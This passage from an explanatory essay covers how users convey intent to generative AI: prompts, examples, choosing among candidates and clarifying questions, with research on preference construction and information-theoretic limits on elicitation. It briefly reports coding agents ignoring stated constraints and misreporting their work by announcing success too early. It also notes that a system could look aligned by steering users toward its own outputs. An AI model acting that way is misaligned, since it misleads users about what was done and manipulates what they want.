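# Choosing among generated outputs, giving examples or writing a specification: ways of telling an AI system what you want

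## What is the gap between what a user wants and what a system pursues?

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, software and other work from requests in ordinary language. With older software, a user who wanted a picture of a mountain opened a drawing program and drew one, choosing every line and seeing its effect at once. With a generative system, the user asks for a picture of a mountain and waits. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a change from specifying operations to specifying outcomes, in which the user describes the result and the system determines how to produce it.

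When a user leaves details out of a request, the system fills them in. This saves a lot of work, but the system can get details wrong that the user cared about. The *intent gap* is the difference between what the user intends and what the system pursues or produces. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the phrase for the distance between informal software requirements and the precise behaviour of a program. The same problem occurs when a system generates pictures or letters.

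"Intent" also needs a definition, because a system could try to match several different things. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates a person's instructions from their intentions, from the preferences their behaviour reveals, and from the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. Matching instructions is not enough, since a system can follow a short request literally and return something useless. Gabriel points out that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people encounter in real life. For measuring the gap, intent means what the user would endorse in the result, including wishes they have not yet formed or put into words. This is close to Gabriel's informed preferences, applied to one piece of work.

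### One icon, several ways of asking

*Underspecification* occurs when several different results would satisfy a request, but the user wants only some of them. For example, a person who has built a walking app might type "an app icon for hiking". A boot, a peak, a compass, a winding path and a cartoon goat would all satisfy this request, but the person would be happy with perhaps two of them.

The user could write a page-long brief asking for a single boot print, white on dark green, flat, readable at fingernail size, with no lettering, and with no mountains because every rival app has mountains. Both this brief and the five-word prompt are *specifications*, statements of what the user wants, written before the work is done. The term also covers lists of rules, tests a program must pass, formal properties a proof must establish, and reward functions, which are formulas that score a system's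 behaviour.

Instead of describing the icons they want, the user could provide a dozen they like and a few they hate, marked as such. This is *teaching by example*, in which the user supplies labelled cases or demonstrations and the system infers the rule behind them. *Iconix* (2026), a paper on icon design, describes a tool for each approach. IconShop draws icons from a text description, and IconDM draws them to match a style reference from the user.

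The third option is to keep the five words and choose from what comes back. In this *generate-and-select* loop, the system produces candidates and the user picks, rejects or corrects them until satisfied. For example, the prototype in *AI-Instruments* (2025) shows four variations of a single prompt in a two-by-two grid. A designer in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) worked this way with the image generator Midjourney, picking the picture nearest to the intended direction and using it as the reference for the next batch.

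The system can also ask questions, such as whether the app is for mountaineers or for families with pushchairs. *Elicitation* is the general term for any procedure that draws out a user's intent, whether the user or the system leads. In practice, people mix all of these methods in one session.

A longer brief is not always better. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) explains that a prompt specifying every object, shadow and texture in an image might need as much detail as the pixels themselves. Almost nobody needs such a prompt, and a good one states what is essential and leaves the rest implicit. On this account, people more often go wrong by leaving out the wrong things than by writing too little.

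### Where the gap arises

Sometimes users have not yet decided what they want. Our hiker may never have considered whether the icon should feel rugged or friendly, in which case no wording could have conveyed a preference. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) lists "what the task should be" among the things that users of language models often do not know when they start typing. How often people form wishes only when they see results is an empirical question with its own literature.

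Users sometimes leave out details they could have stated. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for "a toast for Taylor" while having in mind a warm five-minute speech, with a joke in it, for a best friend's retirement party. In other cases, users can't put what they want into words. For example, a person may recognise the right shade of green instantly but have no way to describe it.

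Other failures are on the system's side. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an Asian student who asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The best figures come from software development. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which the programmer visibly pushed back. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had acted on a misreading of the request, and in 44% of those misreadings, the programmer had left a consequential gap in the prompt. One programmer asked for pagination, wanting page-by-page navigation, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page.

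But a more common complaint than misreading was that the agent broke a constraint the programmer had stated outright, which happened in 38% of episodes. The most frequent cause overall (36%) was failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received, so better wording would have done little for those programmers. The causes are the least certain part of the analysis, because two human annotators agreed on them only 65% of the time. But even if many of those labels are wrong, the analysis shows that a system can be given the user's intent in writing and still pursue something else.

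Finally, the user can misjudge the result and accept work they would reject on a closer look. Terry and colleagues note how much this depends on the material. A person can usually tell at a glance whether a picture will do, while no general procedure can establish that arbitrary code is correct. A glance can still miss problems in an icon. In 2025 Apple introduced new appearances for app icons, including light and dark tints and a clear version, so a boot print that looks good in white on green may vanish in a version its owner never opened. Judging is harder still when agents misreport their own work, as they did in 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, typically by announcing success too early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presented failure scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents and found that the failures they rated most severe were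 also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings of scenarios don't measure what people actually miss, but they suggest that figures based on pushback, like those of Tang and colleagues, leave out some of the worst cases.

Checking the result against the written request also does not ensure that it is what the user wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that written software requirements only approximate what the people who commissioned a program intend, so even a formal proof that the program meets them cannot guarantee that those people will accept it. The requirements are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for intent that a system can satisfy perfectly without doing what the user wants.

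Better AI affects these sources of the gap differently. A more capable model should misread less, but it cannot supply a personal detail that the prompt omits and that nothing in its training makes predictable. *Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) states this as a theorem. The proof is short because the conclusion is nearly contained in the assumptions. If neither the prompt nor the model's prior knowledge carries information about the detail, processing them cannot create any, and the model can only fill in something generic. The result covers a single exchange with no memory. It does not apply when there is a stored profile, a follow-up question or a second round of candidates, since each brings in new information.

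### A grid of methods, and what each one costs

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) classifies ways of conveying a task by how interactive they are and what form the input takes. A method is passive if the user supplies everything at once, and interactive if the system's next query can depend on the user's earlier answers. The input may be labelled examples or free-form language.

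| | Examples | Free-form language |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of cases, and a model learns from them | Prompting: the user writes a description |
| **Interactive** | Active learning: the system picks the case whose label would be most informative, the user labels it, and the cycle repeats | Generative active task elicitation: a language model asks questions or invents test cases, and the user answers freely |

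The hiker's long brief belongs under prompting, and the dozen sample icons belong under supervised learning. The question about mountaineers and pushchairs belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, where Li and colleagues found no existing methods and set out to develop some.

Picking from rounds of candidates is harder to classify. Like active learning, it is interactive and uses examples of a sort, but active learning uses labels to learn a rule that the system will apply to later cases. The hiker wants one icon and can get it without the system learning any rule. Users also rarely just pick a candidate; they add free-form instructions, such as "this one, but drop the sun". And a pick shows only how a candidate compares with the others, so the user may dislike even the best of four icons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a looser framework that suits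 picking better. It treats every kind of feedback, including demonstrations, as a choice from a set of options, so what a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits ratings, corrections and descriptions into the same framework.

The grid says nothing about which method is better. For that Li and colleagues write down a quantity to minimise:

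α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here *s* is whatever the user ends up providing, whether the brief, the labels or the transcript of answers. *C(s)* is the time and mental effort this took, which one might measure by the number of words typed. The function *f* stands for the user's own judgements, for example how much this person would like any given icon, and f̂(s) is the system's version of those judgements, learned from *s*. Li and colleagues call *A* alignment, but they define it as the average difference between *f* and f̂(s), so it measures disagreement, and smaller is better. The weights α and β set the relative importance of effort and disagreement. The best method is the one with the lowest weighted total, averaged over users.

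There is a trade-off between the two terms, which some invented figures for the icon can illustrate. Suppose *C* is the number of minutes the user spends, *A* is the number of details, out of ten, that come out wrong, and α is fixed at 1.

| Method | Minutes (*C*) | Wrong details (*A*) | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 3 | Total, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word prompt | 1 | 6 | **7** | 19 | 61 |
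| Picking from candidates | 8 | 3 | 11 | **17** | 38 |
| Page-long brief | 20 | 1 | 21 | 23 | **30** |

Each method comes out best at one of the weights, though the methods are the same in every column. Someone who needs a placeholder for tomorrow's demo should type five words, while someone about to print the icon on ten thousand water bottles should write the page. So a claim that one method is better than another means little unless we know how serious a mistake would be and whose time is at stake. Li and colleagues avoid choosing the weights in their experiments by giving every participant five minutes and comparing accuracy.

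The formula assumes that *f* exists and doesn't change, and this weakness matters more than the choice of weights. One participant wrote that a valid email address should end in .com or co.uk, then later accepted one ending in .edu. It is unclear which of those judgements the system should be scored against.

### Undecided, incomplete or badly expressed

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and asked what each design assumes about the details a user leaves out. They distinguish three states of intent. Each detail has its own state, so one request can contain all three.

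A detail is *underconstrained* when the user has decided on the goal but left this part open, and any reasonable choice would do. For example, the hiker may not mind which way the boot print points. A detail is *underexpressed* when the user has a definite answer that the system has not received. The green has to match the app's existing menus, but the prompt never mentioned them. A detail is *indeterminate* when the user has no answer yet but is not indifferent. Shown a rugged icon and a friendly one, the hiker would reject one and form a preference by doing so, which psychologists call *preference construction*.

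Only two of these states, underexpressed and indeterminate, threaten the result. An underconstrained detail adds nothing to the intent gap however the system settles it, so a sensible default is enough, and a question would take the user's effort without improving accuracy. An underexpressed detail calls for a question, or for a guess that the user can correct. If the system asks directly about an indeterminate detail, the user may have no answer or make one up on the spot. Candidates give the user something to react to, but they carry a risk because they also shape what the user wants. Ram and colleagues write that, in systems that work by offering options, "a different candidate set would have produced a different intent".

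The system cannot tell the three states apart, because it has only the prompt, which doesn't mention colour. The user may not know which state they are in either. Ram and colleagues count a detail as underconstrained whether the user left it open deliberately or never thought about it, but a user who never thought about the background may turn out to have strong views when they see an orange one. Ram and colleagues' coding does not separate these cases because it records what designs presume, and a published paper cannot show what users had in mind.

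In most cases of every kind, though, the systems in the review are designed to show the user something and wait for a reaction, probably because candidates have become so easy to generate. Ram and colleagues consider this a mismatch when the user's intent is already well formed. For example, the hiker who already knows she wants a white boot print on dark green is given four mountains to choose from.

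## Do people know what they want before they see it?

Many users are less sure of what they want than the hiker who already wants a white boot print. If a person forms a wish only on seeing a result, they can't fully describe it beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet. Some of the earliest strong evidence for this comes from psychologists who studied gambles.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

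Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, meaning the average payout per play over many plays. One pair looked like this:

| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

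Each student first chose which bet in a pair to play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play each one. Someone with a settled value for each bet should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. This is called a *preference reversal*, in which people give opposite answers when asked about the same preference in two different ways.

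Nobody played these bets, so carelessness might explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore ran a version with 14 students who played for real money, answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the final one. In 32% of cases the student still chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher, while the opposite reversal happened in 5%. They also interviewed a student who had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600. He priced the bet he had chosen at 400 points each time, and the one he had rejected at 500, 650 and 550.

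Their explanation is that people work out the two answers differently. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting figure, so the amount they could win affects their choice less.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect and designed their experiments around thirteen possible objections, but they still found it, as Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference*. The effect also appears in choices that don't involve gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied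 that only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

Slovic concludes that people facing such questions construct an answer on the spot rather than reading their preferences off a "master list", and that how they are asked affects the answer. Simon et al. (2008) describe research in which people also change their preferences while deciding.

This doesn't apply to every decision. Slovic is writing about decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he reports that economists eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A designer on her fiftieth app icon has had some of that training, but the hiker has had none. If the hiker writes a brief on Monday and picks from candidates on Tuesday, she may well end up with two different icons, even if both systems do exactly what she tells them.

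### Problems that only an attempt makes clear

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, traced a similar difficulty to the problems themselves. They called most social policy problems "wicked" because nobody can describe them definitively. Describing such a problem already requires some idea of the solution, so planners can't fully describe the problem before they start solving it. A planner who hopes to reduce poverty with cash payments needs to know about incomes, while one who hopes to do it through schooling needs to know about schools.

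Rittel and Webber nevertheless had little faith in trial and error for policy. A city cannot build a motorway just to see how it works, because the motorway changes people's lives and is very hard to undo. Mistakes matter less with icons, letters and small programs. The user may still need to see an attempt to understand the request, but a generative system can produce one in seconds and the user can throw it away.

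### Criteria that change during grading

The same circularity appeared when software developers tried to define a good answer from a language model. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. The developer lists criteria and marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool looks for checks that agree with those marks. Nine practitioners used it to evaluate a model that was asked to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets.

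Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting change *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," when trying to decide whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer for a tweet that said "#Nike".

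A criterion added after a new failure looks like a discovery, since the developer presumably never wanted that failure but hadn't thought of it. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, like the person who wrote a rule for email addresses and then accepted one that broke it, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do.

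The setting may also have exaggerated the drift. The researchers supplied the task, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so they had little reason to arrive with firm views. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases come in. Their guess is reasonable, but the study was too short to test it.

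### Wishes that people don't mention

Criteria drift concerns people who have been asked to judge. Ordinary users may not judge at all unless something prompts them. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied systems that generate a small working interface on request. They showed ten people finished interfaces for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event on a budget, and asked what each person would keep or change.

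The ten people made 332 requests for changes. The largest group, 123, concerned how a component behaved. For example, one participant wanted to enter their own numbers and see the result. Another 34 concerned whether a component should be there at all. People also disagreed about the same component. When shown a pie chart of the budget, one participant wanted a second pie chart inside it, another wanted a plain list, and a third rejected the chart.

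Participants often said they had not thought of changes because the interface looked polished. One said he was used to seeing shadows and rounded edges in a finished product, and that he would have known from plain boxes that he could still change things. Another said that once he had seen the page, "nothing better comes to mind", which resembles the attachment designers form to a first design. Others knew what they wanted but feared that a typed request would change the whole page.

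So a user who accepts a result without comment may still want changes. The figure of 332 needs some caution, though, because people who are asked for changes will usually find some, and the count does not show how many of these they would have missed.

Kim and colleagues then built Ditto, a tool that generates interfaces with invitations to change them. It might ask a question before starting, show a rough sketch, or put a mark on a chart that opens a few alternatives. Twelve people each used it in three sessions for their own learning, writing and planning tasks. They saw 330 invitations and acted on 139. They rated 169 of their preferences and said that 63% of those had come from seeing the invitation and had not already been on their minds. One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it".

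Participants rated the invitations they ignored about as welcome as the ones they used (3.97 against 3.98 out of 5), partly because seeing an alternative could confirm that they preferred what they had. They also typed 54 requests into an ordinary prompt box, but the researchers still found eleven wishes that participants never expressed. One person wanted to merge some tabs but was "too lazy to edit that".

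The preferences that emerged in one session did not carry over to the next. Participants chose the same form of interface again no more often than expected by chance. But this is weak evidence of instability, because each session had a different task and the study contained only six pairs of comparable choices. How people liked to be asked seemed steadier, since their receptiveness in the first two sessions predicted their receptiveness in the third.

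Kim and colleagues also report that responses varied more by person than by task. For example, the person accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the questions felt, and the task for 4%. Chance could explain much of this gap. Sorting 36 sessions at random into twelve groups would account for about 31% of the variation, and sorting them into three groups for about 6%. None of these differences reached statistical significance.

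Three of the twelve then used Ditto for their own projects over three to four days. After the third session, it began adapting its questions to a profile of how each person liked to be asked. Several parts of each profile were stable by the second session, but two people's preferred degree of roughness kept changing for longer. A person's own history predicted whether they would act on an invitation only slightly better than the pooled history of all three did. It was better at predicting how two of them would feel about being asked. All three wanted a single profile they could adjust for particular tasks.

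None of these studies compared Ditto with a version that asked nothing, or tested whether the final interfaces worked better. They show that people report new preferences when a system offers them something to react to, but not where those preferences come from. When participants used an invitation to express a preference, they picked one of the offered alternatives 79% of the time. If they had been shown a calendar and a list instead of a kanban board (a board that sorts tasks into columns), they might have reported a preference for calendars.

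### Learning from the outputs, or fitting them too closely

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) addressed this worry in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, using materials from 2024. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. Each participant read a request to a language model, such as someone with Crohn's disease asking for diet advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants then read three answers from different models and could revise their criteria or add new ones.

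People added some of the new criteria because they saw faults in the outputs. After reading an answer that recommended harmful diets, a dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. It is hard to say that the answer created this preference, since the dietitian was using professional knowledge to object to it.

Other new criteria repeated features of the answers people had just seen. One answer opened by saying whether the food was a good choice, and a dietitian added a criterion that answers should do that "right away". Neither the dietitians nor the teachers had written any criteria about visual formatting beforehand. After they saw headings and bullet points, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8. The criteria of experts, lay users and the language models that did the same exercise also began to converge.

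Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or something closer to *overfitting*, which in machine learning means matching the training cases so closely that a model does badly on new ones. People whose standards overfit three sample answers would favor answers that look like those three. The study can't distinguish drift from overfitting because everyone saw the same three answers. Everyone should come to value bullet points whether they really make diet advice easier to use or people simply anchor on what they see.

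The study is also evidence that people have some criteria before they see outputs. Before reading any answers, one dietitian specified cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Participants wrote about as many criteria before seeing the answers as after. People with expertise know a good part of what they want in advance and can write it down. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them anything.

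### How to tell discovery from influence

The most informative experiment would randomly assign which outputs people see. Half the dietitians could read answers with bullet points, and half could read equally good answers in plain prose. If outputs help people discover what they want, the two groups should end up with similar criteria, especially after each has seen a wide range of answers. If outputs create the preference, each group's criteria should drift towards the kind of answer it read. This experiment could test Ram and colleagues' claim that a different set of candidates would have produced a different intent.

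Any such experiment also has to allow for people contradicting themselves anyway. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. The two sets of ratings for that idea agreed only moderately. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of view. So a person who revises a criterion after seeing outputs may have learned something, absorbed something, or just answered differently on a different occasion. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a comparison group that sees no new outputs.

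In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) and most similar studies, people judge answers only by reading them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) instead followed eight people through two weeks and 182 conversations with language models, and asked them to rate some answers again later. Some changed their ratings after they had run the code or cooked the recipe. This looks much more like learning, because the new information came from the code or the food and not from the wording of the answer. If someone still prefers bullet points after a month of following diet advice, that preference would deserve more trust than one formed in fifteen minutes of reading.

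Finally, one could tell people how their preference arose and see whether they keep it. Suppose the hiker learns that she came to like rugged icons in a session where three of the four candidates were rugged. If she looks at a wider range and still wants a rugged one, there is little reason to overrule her. Most people acquired their tastes from what they happened to see, and a preference isn't false because it arose that way.

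I think the present evidence shows that seeing outputs both helps people discover what they want and influences what they want, but that these two processes affect different things. Complaints about errors and omissions seem to come mostly from discovery. Preferences about layout, tone and style are much more open to influence.

### Aiming at a target that moves

The disagreement term in Li and colleagues' formula, A(f, f̂(s)), treats the user's judgements f as fixed. If the exchange changes the user, f also depends on the user's input s, and the term becomes A(f_s, f̂(s)). The system can then make the term small either by getting better at predicting what the user wants or by moving the user towards what it was going to produce anyway. A satisfaction rating at the end of the session is not enough to tell which happened. This concern predates language models, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026)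 points to earlier research on recommender systems that change what their users will prefer later.

A system that treats the user's first answers as fixed has the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune a system that selected research ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in how people rated the unchanged idea. That correction is shaky because the average change, 0.44 points, was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it shows how a system can seem to improve when only the raters' standards have changed.

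People's standards for what is "good enough" seem to change faster than their priorities. In the same study, researchers' scores shifted, but the relative importance they gave to originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. Between 2023 and 2024, users judged unchanged models steadily more harshly, even when the same people were judging, but only their absolute judgements shifted, not their relative ones.

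This suggests asking people for their priorities early and for their thresholds once they have something to look at. Before seeing any candidates, the hiker can probably say that being readable at a small size matters more to her than looking rugged. She can decide how rugged is too rugged when she sees the pictures.

When a preference forms during the exchange, the system has no earlier answer to recover, and the user should also be able to endorse how the preference formed. Slovic quotes a comparison from work on valuing the environment, in which people who design a survey act less like archaeologists uncovering a value and more like architects helping to build one. A generative system should therefore at least show candidates that differ in ways the user might care about, rather than four versions of the output it ranks highest.

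## How much can one choice, one example or one sentence tell the system?

When a user's wishes are reasonably settled, one can calculate how much each kind of input could convey about them. The calculation treats the user's intent as one item on a list of possibilities, called *hypotheses*, and each answer rules some of them out. The hypotheses that fit every answer so far form the *version space*, a term used in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018). *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats an underspecified request as a set of possible results that each answer narrows.

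Suppose the hiker's icon has ten yes-or-no features that describe it completely, such as whether it shows a boot, is flat or has lettering. Each feature doubles the number of possible icons, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities, so finding one icon among 1,024 takes ten bits.

### Picks, sentences and examples

If the system shows four candidates and the hiker picks one, her pick can divide the 1,024 icons into at most four groups, and the largest group must contain at least a quarter of them. A pick among *k* candidates gives at most log₂ *k* bits of information on average, which is two bits when *k* is four. With perfect picks, the list shrinks from 1,024 to 256, 64, 16, 4 and then 1, so the hiker needs at least five rounds.

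She will need more than five picks if the system chooses its candidates badly. To get the full two bits from a pick, the system could show a boot and a peak, each with and without lettering, and keep the other eight features the same. Her pick would then show both which image she prefers and whether she wants lettering, which it couldn't do if all four candidates were boots without lettering.

An answer can carry more information when the user has more possible answers to choose from. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), users can choose as many of the candidates as they like. With four candidates, there are 15 ways to choose at least one, so an answer can carry at most 3.9 bits. Ranking all four has 24 possible outcomes, which raises the limit to 4.6 bits.

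Sentences have a much higher limit. Five words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 1,000⁵ sequences, which is almost 50 bits, though most of the sequences are nonsense. The usual limits are how much the user knows and remembers to mention, and how much of the sentence the system understands. If the hiker's sentence correctly fixes six of the ten features, 16 icons remain. That narrows the options as much as three rounds of picking would, and getting down to one icon will take at least two more rounds.

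But suppose one of the six is wrong. The hiker writes "with lettering" because she has seen it on other icons, although she would prefer hers without it. All 16 remaining icons have lettering, so the one she wants is not among them. Two more rounds of picking can bring her to an icon with nine features right, but she has to revise the text to correct the tenth. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for requests like "an app icon for hiking" that has a panel where users can edit the requirements it has recorded.

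The system could also allow for a mistake from the start. If any one of the six features may be wrong, it must keep 16 + 6 × 16 = 112 icons, and the hiker needs at least four rounds of picking. Allowing for a single error therefore adds back two of the three rounds that the sentence saved.

A sentence can also convey more than its literal meaning. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* uses the example of telling a robot, "Do not go into the water." The robot could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay still. The robot can infer this if it treats the instruction as a choice from all the things the person might have said.

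How much an example tells the system depends on its form. If the hiker marks an icon as good or bad, she gives at most one bit, because there are only two possible answers. If she supplies a reference icon, she has in effect picked it from every icon she could have supplied, which may give many bits. However, the system has no access to the set she chose from. If she took the best of six icons on her phone and all six happened to have rounded corners, a system built to assume she chose freely among 1,024 will infer that she cares about rounded corners. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* identifies this risk for demonstrations, where a person shows a robot what to do and the alternatives are never listed. In its simulations, demonstrations were still the most informative feedback early on, but comparisons became more informative later, when only fine adjustments remained.

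### Choosing the next question

A system that can choose its questions should prefer those that split the remaining hypotheses evenly. If one in 16 of the remaining icons shows a goat, asking whether the hiker wants a goat gives 0.34 bits on average, because she will almost certainly say no. Asking about a feature that half of the icons have gives one bit.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses an active learning rule, which is to always ask the yes-or-no question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Any method needs at least log₂ *N* yes-or-no questions to identify one of *N* hypotheses. Nowak proves that, under certain conditions on the questions and hypotheses, this rule needs at most a constant multiple of that number. The rule looks only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general.

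For most generated work, there is no ready list of hypotheses to split, so Kobalczyk and colleagues approximate one with a language model. The model generates a sample of solutions that fit the request and a few possible questions. It then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were the right one, and asks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly. In an animal-guessing game, this method, with 20 sampled animals and five candidate questions per turn, found the right animal sooner than letting the model choose a question directly. Weighting the animals by the model's probabilities made the questions worse, because those probabilities were a poor guide to the answer.

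Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested programming tasks, where asking for the correct output for a given input worked better than asking whether a proposed test was right. This fits the theory, since an open question has more possible answers. But a program or another model supplied all the answers, so the experiment didn't test the extra work an open question would require of a person. The advantage of calculating the split was also smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the older GPT-3.5, and it may be smaller still for current models. Wen and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit from calculation with simulated users on 29 design tasks. On one measure of similarity to the intended image, questions that a language model chose unaided raised the score from 0.47 to 0.60, while calculated questions raised it only to 0.61.

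### When people answer imperfectly

In the method described so far, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the right icon. Nowak avoids this by giving every hypothesis a weight that never falls to zero. After each answer, the system multiplies the weights of the hypotheses consistent with it by 1 − β and the weights of the inconsistent ones by β, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. If β is 0.1, an icon that is inconsistent with one answer falls to a ninth of its previous weight relative to the consistent icons, and later answers can raise it again. In the lettering example, this allows the hiker's picks to outweigh her sentence.

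The system could instead ask each question several times and accept the majority answer, but Nowak's bounds suggest that this takes more questions. It also works only if the errors are independent, and a hiker who thinks "flat" means "dull" will give the same wrong answer every time.

Even occasional errors remove much of the information in a reply. When both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, a reply that is always right carries one bit, but one that is right 90% of the time carries only 0.53 bits. Six features stated with that reliability together carry 3.2 bits instead of six.

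With picks, the chance of error depends on what is on offer. The usual way to describe this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each candidate a score *r* for how much the user likes it and sets the probability of picking A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This logistic curve gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. With more than two candidates, the probability of picking one is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each candidate's score. Many versions multiply the scores by a constant that represents how consistently the person chooses.

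The model shows why near-equal candidates teach so little. Suppose the system knows how far apart two icons are in the hiker's esteem but has no idea which one is ahead:

| Difference in score | Chance that she picks the one she prefers | Information in her pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 99% | 0.94 bits |

When a user likes two icons almost equally, her pick between them is almost random, and the system would need hundreds of such picks to learn as much as it would from one clear choice.

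In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a popular method for teaching robots, a form of *reward learning* in which the system infers a reward function from the user's choices. The method describes each possible movement by features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown, and each comparison between two movements makes some weights more plausible and others less.

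Suppose the robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would cut the possibilities in half, but almost nobody can tell these speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, by the measure used in the method they criticise, no question beats showing the user several identical movements.

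Their alternative is to maximise the information that the answer is expected to provide about the weights, which they rewrite as a difference:

information = (system's uncertainty about the answer) − (user's own uncertainty about the answer)

Both uncertainties are measured in bits, and the second is an average over the preferences the user might have. If the two movements are identical, neither the system nor the user can predict the answer, so the difference is zero. The best question is one that the user can easily answer but the system can't.

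Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods with 15 people who watched simulated robots and 12 who watched a real one. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the new method's questions easier. In the two simulations where they also compared the final results, they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. So easier questions don't necessarily make the system learn less well.

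Bıyık and colleagues show that a system that picks the most informative question each time gets at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it asks three times as many questions. Their result relies on the fact that mutual information has diminishing returns.

### Searching without a list of features

Ten yes-or-no features are a simplification, because many visual choices lie on continuous scales, such as the brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint of a photograph. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches combinations of such settings using only the user's picks. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) sets the goal of finding the best setting with as few comparisons as possible.

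The system begins with a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which gives every setting an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so a pick also says something about settings nearby. After each pick, the system uses a choice model such as Bradley–Terry to update the scores. It then needs a rule for deciding what to show next. A common one is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a new candidate would beat the best so far, counting zero whenever it would be worse:

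EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

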